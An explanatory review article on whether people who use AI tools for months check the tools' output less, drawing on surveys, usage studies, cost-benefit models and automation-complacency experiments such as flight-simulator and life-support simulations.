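# Do experienced users check AI suggestions less over time?

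## What is claimed and how checking is measured

Many professionals now do part of their work with software that drafts, suggests or analyses for them. Programmers use coding assistants that suggest the next lines of code. Lawyers and researchers ask chatbots to summarise documents, and some doctors read scans with software that marks suspicious areas. Agents, a newer kind of tool, carry out several steps from one written request, such as loading a dataset, then writing and running the analysis code. All these systems make mistakes, and the mistakes often look like correct work. The usual safeguard is for a person to check the output before relying on it.

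The claim is that a professional new to an AI tool reads its output carefully, finds most of it right, and over some months slides into habitual acceptance. This means accepting output routinely, without deciding each time whether to check it. The professional would then miss mistakes they would have caught in the first week. The claim has two parts that need separate evidence: individual people check less as the months pass, and they check less than the tool's real error rate warrants.

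A low level of checking is weak evidence that checking has declined. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system for literature reviews, 22 of 63 participants said after only brief use that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. They might act differently with a real review. But if those 22 people weren't checking a year later, it would be wrong to attribute that to the year of use, since they were already willing to skip checking at the start.

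### Two kinds of experience

"Experienced user" can refer to tool tenure, which is how long or over how many sessions a person has used a given AI tool, or to domain expertise, which is skill in the work itself. A radiologist with thirty years of practice may have used the software for only a week. The claim that experienced users check less over time is about tool tenure. Domain expertise could well have the opposite effect, since a person who knows the work is better able to spot errors.

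Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same agent and 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave, using a dataset with no record of who had left. Without guidance, the agent invented a substitute for the missing record from the same variables it then used for prediction, so the model's accuracy of about 90% was meaningless. Two experts and no novices noticed this circularity in their own models. The four participants who gave the agent critical guidance at the review stage were all experts, but three of the eight experts showed no understanding of what they had produced. One of those three handed the work to several sub-agents and ran out of time before looking at the result.

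This study provides evidence about expertise, but its expertise score mixes experience in a skill with experience using AI. The score combined four questions about each of seven skills: years of experience, confidence, how often the person did such work without AI, and how often they did it with AI. A quarter of the items thus measured AI-assisted work. The study did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show how checking changes as people keep using AI.

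Other research also fails to separate experience in a field from experience with AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and sorted the participants into novices and a single group of "Domain/AI Users". In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose users differed in domain experience, only five of which analysed the effect of that difference. It is clearer to record both kinds of experience separately, as *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) did. It observed ten researchers who study the arrangement of cells in tissue, and recorded each person's years in the field (two to six) and whether they had previously used an agent that runs analysis code (four had).

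### What counts as checking

Verification effort is the time, attention and actions a person spends checking whether an AI output is right before using it. It comes in degrees. Hugie and colleagues coded 104 glances, 75 close inspections and 22 cases of someone returning to inspect the same result, and they warn that these counts don't measure time spent or errors found.

The check rate is the share of AI outputs that a person checks at all. Surveys rarely measure it this way. *Alignment Debt* (2025) separately measures whether respondents cross-check AI output against any outside source and how many kinds of source they use. This split is useful because someone can keep checking but do less of it each time. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, whether they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and 67.3% agreed.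 That figure is a share of people, so it could include both someone who checks one answer in three and someone who checks them all.

The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous AI outputs that a person notices and stops. Calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. It can be low even when the check rate is high, because a person can look at an error without recognising it. For example, the agent flagged some suspiciously large cells, and one of the biologists examined them and attributed their size to the tissue. The actual cause was that the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for drawing cell boundaries.

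The acceptance rate is the share of displayed AI suggestions that a user accepts. Coding tools log it automatically, so the data are plentiful, but users may check a suggestion before accepting it, afterwards, or both. Hugie and colleagues cite a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which 21 programmers spent an average of 22.4% of their session time thinking about and verifying suggestions, and did some of the verifying after accepting them.

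Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is correct. If a user must either accept or stop each output, the rate of over-reliance on wrong outputs is 100% minus the catch rate. Many experiments report a looser measure, either how often people agree with the AI or how often they switch to its answer after giving their own (the switch fraction). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats such figures as descriptions of how much people rely on AI, and Raees and Papangelis point out that neither agreement nor switching shows whether the reliance was appropriate. For example, agreeing with a system 95% of the time is appropriate if the system is right 95% of the time and the user disagrees only when it is wrong.

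Each kind of evidence gives a view of some of these measures and leaves others out.

| Kind of evidence | What it can measure | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | Catch rate and over-reliance, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong; sometimes check rate | Behaviour after months of real work |
| Usage records from coding tools | Acceptance rate, approvals, interruptions | Whether the user read the output, and whether it was right |
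| Eye-tracking and viewing time | Part of verification effort: where a person looks and for how long | Whether the looking led to a correct judgement |
| Worker surveys | People's own account of their effort and habits | What they do |
| Clinical and legal records | Edits, and errors that later came to light | Errors that nobody found, and so the full catch rate |

A rise in the acceptance of code suggestions is only indirect evidence about checking, as is a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers described their own critical thinking.

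### Why a check rate can fall

The following numbers are hypothetical. A user receives 100 AI outputs a month. In month 1, the AI errs on 20 of them and the user checks 80%. In month 6, the AI errs on 5 and the user checks 40%. The user checks right and wrong outputs at the same rate and catches every error in the outputs they check. The last column shows a second version of month 6, in which the user also checks 40% but the AI still errs on 20.

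| | Month 1 | Month 6, better AI | Month 6, same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Outputs checked | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Errors that pass | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Acceptance rate, if the user rejects only caught errors | 84% | 98% | 92% |
| Checks needed to find one error | 5 | 20 | 5 |

With the better AI, fewer errors pass in month 6 than in month 1, although the catch rate has halved. With the same AI, three times as many errors pass in month 6 as in month 1. The check rate and catch rate are identical in the two versions, so they can't be used to distinguish them. The acceptance rate rises in both, but it rises more in the harmless version, the one with the better AI. The two versions differ in the AI's error rate, which most records of real use do not contain.

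Improvement in the AI is thus one explanation for a falling check rate. It gives the user a reason to check less, since a check that used to find an error one time in five now finds one in twenty. How much less depends on the harm a missed error would do. Making twenty checks to find one ugly sentence is not worth the time, but making twenty to find one wrong drug dose is, and in that case the user in the middle column has cut back too far. Volume also matters, because a user who takes 200 outputs a month from the better AI, at the same rates, lets 6 errors through, more than in month 1.

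The user may also have learned which outputs need checking. If all 20 errors in the last column are among the 40 outputs that contain figures or citations, a user who has worked this out can check only those 40 and catch every error, at half the check rate of month 1. A negligent user could have the same check rate, so the rate alone cannot distinguish the two. Among the chatbot users whom Pyae surveyed, 68.0% said they always verify factual content, and 36.6% said they always verify creative ideas. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, interprets lighter checking on simple, well-defined problems as an appropriate adjustment to the task. Neither result shows that users learned to be selective from using the tool, or that they chose well.

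A third possibility is that the average falls because the users who check most stop using the tool, even though no individual checks less. Suppose that five users check all their outputs and five check 60%, for an average of 80%. The first five find the tool more trouble than it is worth and stop using it. By month 6 the average has dropped to 60%, though each remaining user checks as much as before. This can happen even if the remaining users aren't careless, because people for whom the tool works well are more likely to keep using it and have less reason to check.

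Only the remaining explanation, that scrutiny fell without good reason, matches the claim. Automation researchers call the general pattern automation complacency, in which a person monitors an automated system less closely than its real error rate warrants. More than one explanation can apply at once. If an AI improved by half while its users cut their checking by nine tenths, only part of that drop would be sensible.

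### The same people, or different people

Researchers can study the effects of months of use either by comparing the same people at different times or by comparing new users with long-standing ones at a single moment. The second method is far easier, but it doesn't separate the effects of use from differences between the people who started early and stayed and those who didn't.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude chatbot, took the second approach in its March *Economic Index* report. It defined high-tenure users as those who had signed up at least six months earlier. They were much less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a bare instruction, and more likely to work through it with Claude in several rounds. Working in several rounds is not the same as checking, so this is only indirect evidence against the claim. Anthropic also gives reasons for caution: early adopters were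 self-selected, they may have been programmers from the start, and people who signed up a year ago and then left do not appear in the data.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) shows how far the two comparisons can diverge. Hicke and Tomlinson analysed conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone active in the preceding three months so that most trajectories would begin near the user's first conversation. Habits changed a good deal across all users. Simple factual lookups, for instance, fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%. Individual users changed only slightly between the first and last quarters of their active days. The corresponding shifts in the whole population were about three times as large, because later arrivals had different habits. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports something similar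 from an online practice platform. Established users there did not move toward a style of practice associated with AI prompts when ChatGPT came out, and the difference between cohorts came mainly from who joined afterwards. Neither study measured checking, but they make it plausible that average checking could decline in a company's records with hardly any individual checking less.

Repeating a survey does not by itself solve this problem. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. But the waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, with some dropping out and others joining, and the analysis compares whole waves, so it cannot show how many individuals changed. To study checking, the survey asked people who had used ChatGPT on a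 problem whether they could prove the answer correct, which measures their confidence rather than whether they checked.

Following the same people rules out the third explanation, about who stays, but not the first two, because the model behind a product may change during the study and users may learn where it fails. A convincing test would have to follow the same professionals for months, record what they checked, and establish independently which outputs were wrong. Such studies are scarce. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that most evaluations of AI tools for judging online information look at the moment of use, although in many settings the effect of repeated use on the user matters more. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers, and they describe the development of reliance over time as under-explored.

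## Why repeated use could reduce checking

Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have described several processes that could make a person check less after months with the same tool. Only some of these are sensible. The different processes would also lead to different behaviour when the stakes rise or the tool gets worse, so a study that recorded how people check in those conditions could tell them apart.

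### Weighing the cost of a check

A check takes time, and the user gets something for that time only if the output contains an error and the check finds it. A user who weighs this up would check when

p × d × L > c

A user can expect a check to save time when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the error rate the user believes the AI has, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the time lost to an error that gets through, and c is the time the check takes. If a check takes 2 minutes and finds 70% of errors, and an error that gets through takes an hour to fix, checking is worthwhile when p is above 2 / (0.7 × 60), or about 4.8%.

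The user's estimate of p changes with experience. A user might start out expecting one output in ten to be wrong, about as firmly as if they had already seen ten outputs, one of them wrong. Statisticians write this as a Beta(1,9) distribution, which has a mean of 10%. Each further output that seems correct adds one to the total, so after n of them the mean is 1/(10 + n). The mean reaches the threshold of 1/21 after 11 such outputs and falls below it, to about 4.5%, after 12. By the rule, the user should then stop checking, perhaps on their first day with the tool. If an error lost the user ten hours instead of one, the threshold would be about 0.48%, and the same user would need to see 201 seemingly correct outputs in a row to fall below it.

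This user treats every output that passes a check as correct, although the check misses 30% of errors. A user who allowed for those misses would need 17 checks that find no error, instead of 12.

People do seem to weigh checks in roughly this way, at least over short periods. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five online experiments with 731 participants in total. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and the exit a simulated AI had picked, then gave their own answer. The AI was right 80% of the time. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they accepted its errors more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which take less effort to solve. In the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance, because people could follow the line and see it pass through a wall.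 A written list of moves, which they had to trace step by step, made no detectable difference. Colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall reduced over-reliance to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. In terms of the rule, the highlighting lowered c and probably raised d.

Another of the experiments varied L by offering each of 114 people a bonus of one cent per correct answer on some of the largest mazes and fifty cents on others. They accepted fewer of the AI's errors when fifty cents was at stake. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable feature of human thinking. However, their experiments recorded answers rather than checks, and each lasted a single session. They also withheld feedback during the test phase so participants' opinion of the AI would not shift. The results support the idea that people weigh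 the effort of checking against what is at stake, but they can't show how p changes with months of use.

The account also risks fitting opposite results. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, cite an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated content as tasks called for more higher-order thinking, which looks like the reverse of the maze result. A defender can reply that difficulty makes a maze harder to check, while in writing it makes users think the AI is wrong more often. That may be right, but unless someone measures p and c beforehand, the account fits either result. Vasconcelos and colleagues made some progress towards measuring them in their last experiment, when they estimated how much money an explanation was worth to each of 76 people. Explanations were worth more when the maze was harder and when the explanations were easier to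 read.

### The case for checking less

If the rule is right, a user who checks less over time may be doing the job well. When an AI errs on 1% of its outputs, checking 100 of them takes 200 minutes and saves an average of 42 minutes. A person who keeps checking every output for a year wastes most of the time spent checking, and in a busy job this leaves less time for other work that also needs care.

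Early checks also have a benefit that the rule leaves out. In the first week, users learn something from each check about how often the tool fails and on what, and they can use that knowledge for months. The hundredth check on the same type of task adds very little. So even with a tool that never improves, an ideally rational user would check more than the rule requires at first, then less as they learned.

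Other safeguards also affect the threshold. If a colleague reviews the work and catches half of the remaining errors with little effort, L halves and the threshold doubles to about 9.5%. The user in the example would then have reason to check only at the very start.

A missed error does not show that the person was careless. In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued this about operators who monitor automatic systems. Even an operator who checks each display as often as is ideal will miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything at once. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than the ideal.

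This is a strong case, but it depends on the user having the right values for L and p. The user may bear only part of the loss. If a client loses 40 of the 60 minutes, a user who counts only their own 20 has a threshold of about 14%, and would not check a tool they expected to fail one time in ten. Users may also leave rare disasters out of L. If one error in a hundred loses 100 hours instead of one, the average loss roughly doubles and the correct threshold drops to about 2.4%. Most users will never have met that one error, so they have no reason from experience to include it.

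### Errors that stay hidden

Users can't look up p, though occasionally someone tells them. In an experiment described by Harvard's D3 Institute, recruiters who knew they had a weaker AI stayed more vigilant. Users who aren't told have to estimate p from the errors they see, which are a biased sample.

Suppose that the AI errs on 8% of outputs, a check takes 2 minutes and finds 70% of errors, and each error found saves 60 minutes. Checking is worthwhile, because an average check saves 0.08 × 0.7 × 60 = 3.4 minutes. But a user who checks only half of the outputs sees errors in just 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.8% of all outputs. If they assume the rest are correct, they wrongly conclude that checking takes more time than it saves. They then check less and see even fewer errors. At a check rate of 25%, they would see errors in 1.4% of outputs.

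The mistake is to count unchecked outputs as correct. A user who divided the errors found by the number of checks would get an error rate of 5.6%, which is above the threshold, and would keep checking. With these numbers, anyone who checks fewer than about 85% of outputs and assumes the rest are correct will estimate an error rate below the threshold.

Checking everything at the start gives only partial protection. If 5.6% of checks find an error, the chance that 12 in a row find nothing is 0.944¹², or about 50%. About half of the users who begin with a Beta(1,9) belief could therefore stop checking after their first 12 outputs purely by chance. After that, they would learn about errors only when one causes visible trouble.

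In the 1990s, the German psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt developed a more general theory of this kind, called learned carelessness. A person who ignores a safety rule and comes to no harm develops the attitude that all is well and will stay well. This happens especially with risks that people think they can control, such as hurrying down a flight of stairs. The person then has less reason to look for warning signs, and so is less likely to correct the attitude. According to this theory, someone who skips ten checks and hears no complaint counts all ten outputs as successes, despite having learned almost nothing about them.

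The theory implies that checking should fall fastest where errors take longest to surface. A lawyer may not discover a badly drafted clause for years, whereas a programmer's faulty code can crash within seconds. The theory also implies that checking should rise sharply after one painful error, then decline again after a period without noticed errors.

Lüdtke and Möbus (2005), in *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*, built the process into a simulated airline pilot. They wanted to predict where a pilot's mental version of a procedure would drift from the correct one while the cockpit was still being designed. The simulation shows that engineers can state the theory precisely enough to draw predictions from it, but it does not show how often real pilots, or AI users, become careless in this way.

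### Acceptance as a habit

Repeated use could make accepting AI suggestions a habit, whatever the user believes about how often they are wrong. *A New Look at Habits and the Habit-Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) describes a habit as a learned link between a setting and a response. After enough repetition, the setting triggers the response directly, regardless of the person's original goal. Accepting AI output has many of the features that help a habit form. The suggestion appears in the same place on the screen, the user presses the same key, and a finished piece of work is the immediate reward.

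It's hard to say how long this would take. Lally and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to do something simple every day in the same situation for 12 weeks, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast. Among the volunteers whose data the researchers could fit with a curve, the behaviour took a median of 66 days to approach its most automatic level, with estimates from 18 to 254 days. Some AI users accept dozens of suggestions a day, so those numbers don't carry over directly. Repetition alone may also not be enough to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the balance between goals and habits*, tried to create habits through extra training in five experiments and failed each time.

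The usual test for a habit is whether it continues after the reason for it has gone. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who habitually ate popcorn at films ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh. When they had to use the hand they didn't normally eat with, which broke the routine, they ate less of the stale popcorn. A user with a habit of accepting AI suggestions would keep accepting them after the AI got worse, and might start reading them again if a redesign moved the accept button.

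Monitoring can also decline through simple learning, even without a full habit. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of a network of simple units that learns as the links between them grow stronger or weaker. It reproduces the drop in monitoring that laboratory studies find under automation, and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator. Networks like this don't calculate whether a check is worth the effort. A decline that looks like a decision could therefore come from simple learning, although a model that fits the data doesn't prove that people work the same way.

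Checking can become a habit too. Pyae found no detectable link between how much chatbot users trusted the answers and whether they said they double-checked them (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), and takes this as a sign that checking had become routine. That reading is tentative because Pyae measured trust and checking with one survey question each, and the correlation moved to −0.12 after Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every item. Still, if routines form early and persist, what a person does in the first few weeks may matter more than how many months they use the tool.

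### When errors become rare

A person can also look at every output and still catch a smaller share of the errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers search for tools among other objects in images modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. The volunteers looked at every image throughout, so the check rate stayed at 100% while d fell.

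People who seldom find a target may miss more of them because they stop searching sooner or because they want more evidence before reporting one. In later experiments, reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced much of the effect to wanting more evidence. They also found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep catching rare targets afterwards.

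Some of the misses may have come from pressing the wrong key in haste. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), volunteers could take back their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. But *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) offered the same option with more cluttered, baggage-like images. People still missed many of the rare targets, so haste can't explain all the misses.

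If reviewers of AI output behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, a better AI would lower their catch rate but still leave fewer errors in the finished work. In 1,000 outputs, they would miss 16 of 100 errors at a 10% error rate and 3 of 10 at a 1% error rate. The danger is assuming that a person who caught 84% of errors when errors were common will still do so when errors are rare. A lower catch rate also makes checking harder to justify. If d falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 4.8% to about 6.7%.

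It is uncertain how well this transfers to professional work with AI. Finding a tool in a cluttered picture is more like reading a scan than judging a legal argument. The effect also comes from how rare errors are, not from how long someone has used the AI tool, so a new user of a very accurate one could show it within one session, while someone two years into using an unreliable one might not show it at all.

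### Competition for attention

People usually have other tasks to do while they check AI output. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately. In automation bias, people follow a decision aid instead of looking at the other information available to them. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both.

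According to the review, complacency arises when people juggle several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People shift their attention to the manual work because it won't get done otherwise, which is sensible up to a point. Both novices and experts in the work are susceptible, and practice alone doesn't eliminate the problem. The review also links the pattern to learned carelessness. People become more likely to neglect the automated task as long as their lapses have no visible consequences, and less likely to do so after they notice a failure.

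In this explanation, tool tenure affects checking indirectly. Someone who watched the AI closely in the first week may, by the sixth month, use the time it frees up to answer e-mail while it works, even if their opinion of it hasn't changed. If this explains the decline, users should check more in a quieter week, even with the same AI and the same stakes. Neither habit nor a lower estimate of p would explain that increase, but a cost-benefit account could, because checking displaces less work when there is little else to do.

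Users can also stop paying attention during a check. They may open the output and scroll to the end while tired or thinking about something else. A usage log would record this as a check, but d would be close to zero.

### Telling the explanations apart

All of these processes can produce the same decline in checking, so observing the decline for longer won't distinguish them. Changing something and seeing how users respond is more informative.

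| Explanation | What drives the decline | Response to an announced rise in stakes | Response to an unannounced rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit decision | A lower estimate of p, or costlier checks | More checking at once | More checking as errors come to light |
| Learned carelessness | Skipped checks that caused no visible harm | Small until something goes wrong | Late, then sharp after a visible failure |
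| Habit | Repetition in the same setting | Late or none while the setting stays the same | Late or none while the setting stays the same |
| Low prevalence | Few errors in recent outputs | More looking, but many rare errors still missed | Catch rate recovers after a run of errors with feedback |
| Competing tasks | Other work that needs attention | Depends on whether the other work can wait | Little change while the workload stays high |

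The difference between deciding case by case and acting from habit is clearest when a change in the stakes is announced. Suppose a manager tells an analyst that from Monday the AI's reports will go straight to customers instead of to a colleague, so the analyst knows that the stakes, L, have risen. An analyst who decides case by case will check more on Monday, while one who acts from habit will carry on as before or change only after several reminders.

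A hidden rise in the error rate is a much weaker test. If a user checks 10% of outputs, the error rate rises to 8%, and checking catches 70% of errors, the user will find an error only about once in every 180 outputs. A rational user could therefore take weeks to respond, and until then would look like a habitual one. An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling users that the tool has become less reliable, or by planting errors too obvious to miss.

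Changes that shouldn't affect checking can also help test whether habit is the cause. For example, a new screen layout alters neither the stakes nor the error rate. If users check more after the accept button moves, habit is a good candidate for why they checked less before, provided the new layout hasn't also made checking easier.

The processes can also follow one another in the same person. A user may reasonably decide in the second month to stop checking routine outputs, and by the eighth month this may have become a habit. The habit causes no problems until the company replaces the model or gives the user riskier work. The reasons for the original decision then no longer hold, but the user still doesn't check. Whether the decline in checking is rational therefore depends on when it is assessed, and a study that ended before the change would not detect a problem.

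The bonus experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues has roughly the right design for testing whether habit reduces checking. The bonus changed halfway through, and the same people were less willing to accept wrong answers when it was larger. But they solved only 16 mazes in the test phase, which is far too few for a habit to form. A more informative experiment would make the same change with professionals who have used one tool for six months, and compare them with colleagues who started using it a week ago.

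## Experiments on checking over repeated trials

Experiments can show whether the catch rate changes from one trial to the next, but they use a few hours in a laboratory to represent months of work. The participants are also often students or paid volunteers who have little to lose from a mistake.

### Watching an automatic system

By the early 1990s, NASA's system for reporting aircraft incidents had a category for pilot complacency, but there was little experimental evidence that automation makes people monitor badly. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first evidence of how such complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, had already described what appears to be the same experiment.

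Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level. A computer handled the third task, watching four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. Normally the computer detected a fault and corrected it within four seconds. When it failed to, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press the right key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the automation was not fully reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

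For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these people, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. In both groups, the computer therefore missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, which people had to catch themselves.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the group whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more of the computer's failures than the group whose computer had constant reliability. The variable group's catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The variable group did no worse at the joystick and fuel tasks, so it had not neglected them to watch the gauges.

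The gap between the groups is clear, but it is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because it grew as a result of the variable group improving. The constant group spotted faults well during ten minutes of manual practice, then monitored poorly once the computer took over and did not get better. If that pattern carried over to AI tools, a new user would check poorly from the first day and about as poorly in the sixth month.

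Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted the difference from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer. She proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view becomes firmer each time the device behaves the same way. If the device's reliability keeps changing, no fixed view can form.

Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the computer missed two faults per block or seven, which is harder to explain. On the cost-benefit account, people with the worse computer should have looked at the gauges more often. The low-prevalence effect also predicts that they would catch a larger share of the failures, since they had more than three times as many to find. Neither difference appeared, although with so few people a moderate one could easily have gone undetected. One possible reason is that nobody had told these people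 how unreliable their computer was, whereas the recruiters described by Harvard's D3 Institute knew they had a weaker AI.

Workload mattered too. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This supports the explanation that monitoring suffers when other tasks compete for attention, and it means the result may not apply to someone who reads an AI's output while doing nothing else.

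For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the variable group, even though both groups now had to find every fault themselves. The constant group may have learned little from the faults it missed earlier, because a missed fault left few signs. If nobody pressed the key within ten seconds, the simulator corrected the fault and the pointer returned to normal.

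### What people stop checking

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) had engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. A decision aid proposed a diagnosis. The readings that could confirm the diagnosis appeared only when the student clicked on them, for ten seconds at a time, so the log showed which readings each student had opened before ordering a repair.

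In the first experiment, 56 students trained for a day and then completed five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen students never had the aid. The other 42 had it for the three middle blocks, in one of three versions that differed in how much of the repair they left to the student. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then got the next one wrong. The researchers had warned these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and had told them to check its diagnoses.

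Manzey and his colleagues had worked out beforehand which readings a person had to open to be certain of each diagnosis, and which were useful but not necessary. Over the three blocks, the students opened significantly fewer readings overall. But neither the share of necessary readings they opened, about 93.5%, nor the time they took before ordering a repair changed significantly.

Checking declined mostly because the students learned which readings they needed for a diagnosis and stopped opening the rest. A cruder measure, such as the number of readings opened per diagnosis, would have made this look like growing carelessness. Usage logs from AI tools generally don't show which parts of an output a user needed to check, so researchers can't use them to tell selective checking from carelessness.

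The students did skip more steps when a proper check took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, which took two readings, and 91.1% for the hardest, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. The students whose aid carried out the entire repair skipped the most steps on these hard faults. They usually opened the readings but left out the interventions. These results fit the cost-benefit account, as did those of the maze experiments.

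Despite this checking, 18 of the 42 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of those 18, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard to identify.

In the log, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who missed it spent the same time as usual. This suggests that those who missed it never noticed anything odd. Manzey and his colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that people go through the steps of a check without taking in the result. The extra time doesn't show that slower reading prevents errors, since the students who caught the error may have slowed down because they had already noticed something odd.

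A second experiment, with 88 new students, tested this more directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped a necessary step. The other five had opened everything, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which the aid's diagnosis implied, but the reading had shown a much lower one. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

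A log that only counts checks would not reveal this problem. But the experiments don't show that the problem gets worse with practice. Each student in the first experiment saw only one wrong diagnosis, so there was no earlier catch rate for comparison.

### Longer use, and one early failure

The second experiment did vary how long people used the aid before it failed. Half of the students received the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, at the end of a single 30-minute block, and the other half received it after 20 correct ones and two hours of work. Half of each group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. All the students used the version of the aid that carried out the whole repair. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

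| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |
| Total | 6 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 11 of 88 |

The students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made about as many errors as those who had seen 5. This surprised the researchers, since people who become less careful as correct diagnoses accumulate should make more errors. The students who worked for two hours also did not make fewer of the necessary checks as time went on. Neither result supports the claim that people check less with use, but the evidence against it is weak. With 44 students in each group, the data are still compatible with an increase in errors of about ten percentage points, and 20 diagnoses is very few compared with the thousands of outputs a professional might see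 in a year.

The early failure had a much larger effect. Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had experienced one opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Across the whole experiment, 4.5% of the students with an early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with about 20% of the rest. The training included a warning that the aid could be wrong, so experiencing a failure must have had an effect beyond that of the warning.

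The failure also changed checking for longer than it changed trust. Students' trust ratings fell sharply after the aid failed and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed nearly complete the whole time. Checking did not later decline within two hours, as learned carelessness predicts it would, though it might still decline over weeks.

These students may have learned so much from failures, and the constant group in the flight simulator so little, because errors in the life-support task are visible and inconvenient. After a wrong repair, the warning light stays red and the operator has to control the system by hand until the right repair is done. Many AI errors are more like the missed gauge faults, because nobody points them out.

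### Training with failures

In a study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them experienced rare failures of the aid during training. These participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but the training did not eliminate incomplete checking. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants (about five people) followed it. According to Manzey and colleagues, most of these people had not checked the diagnosis properly, and few of the participants who fully checked the diagnosis accepted it.

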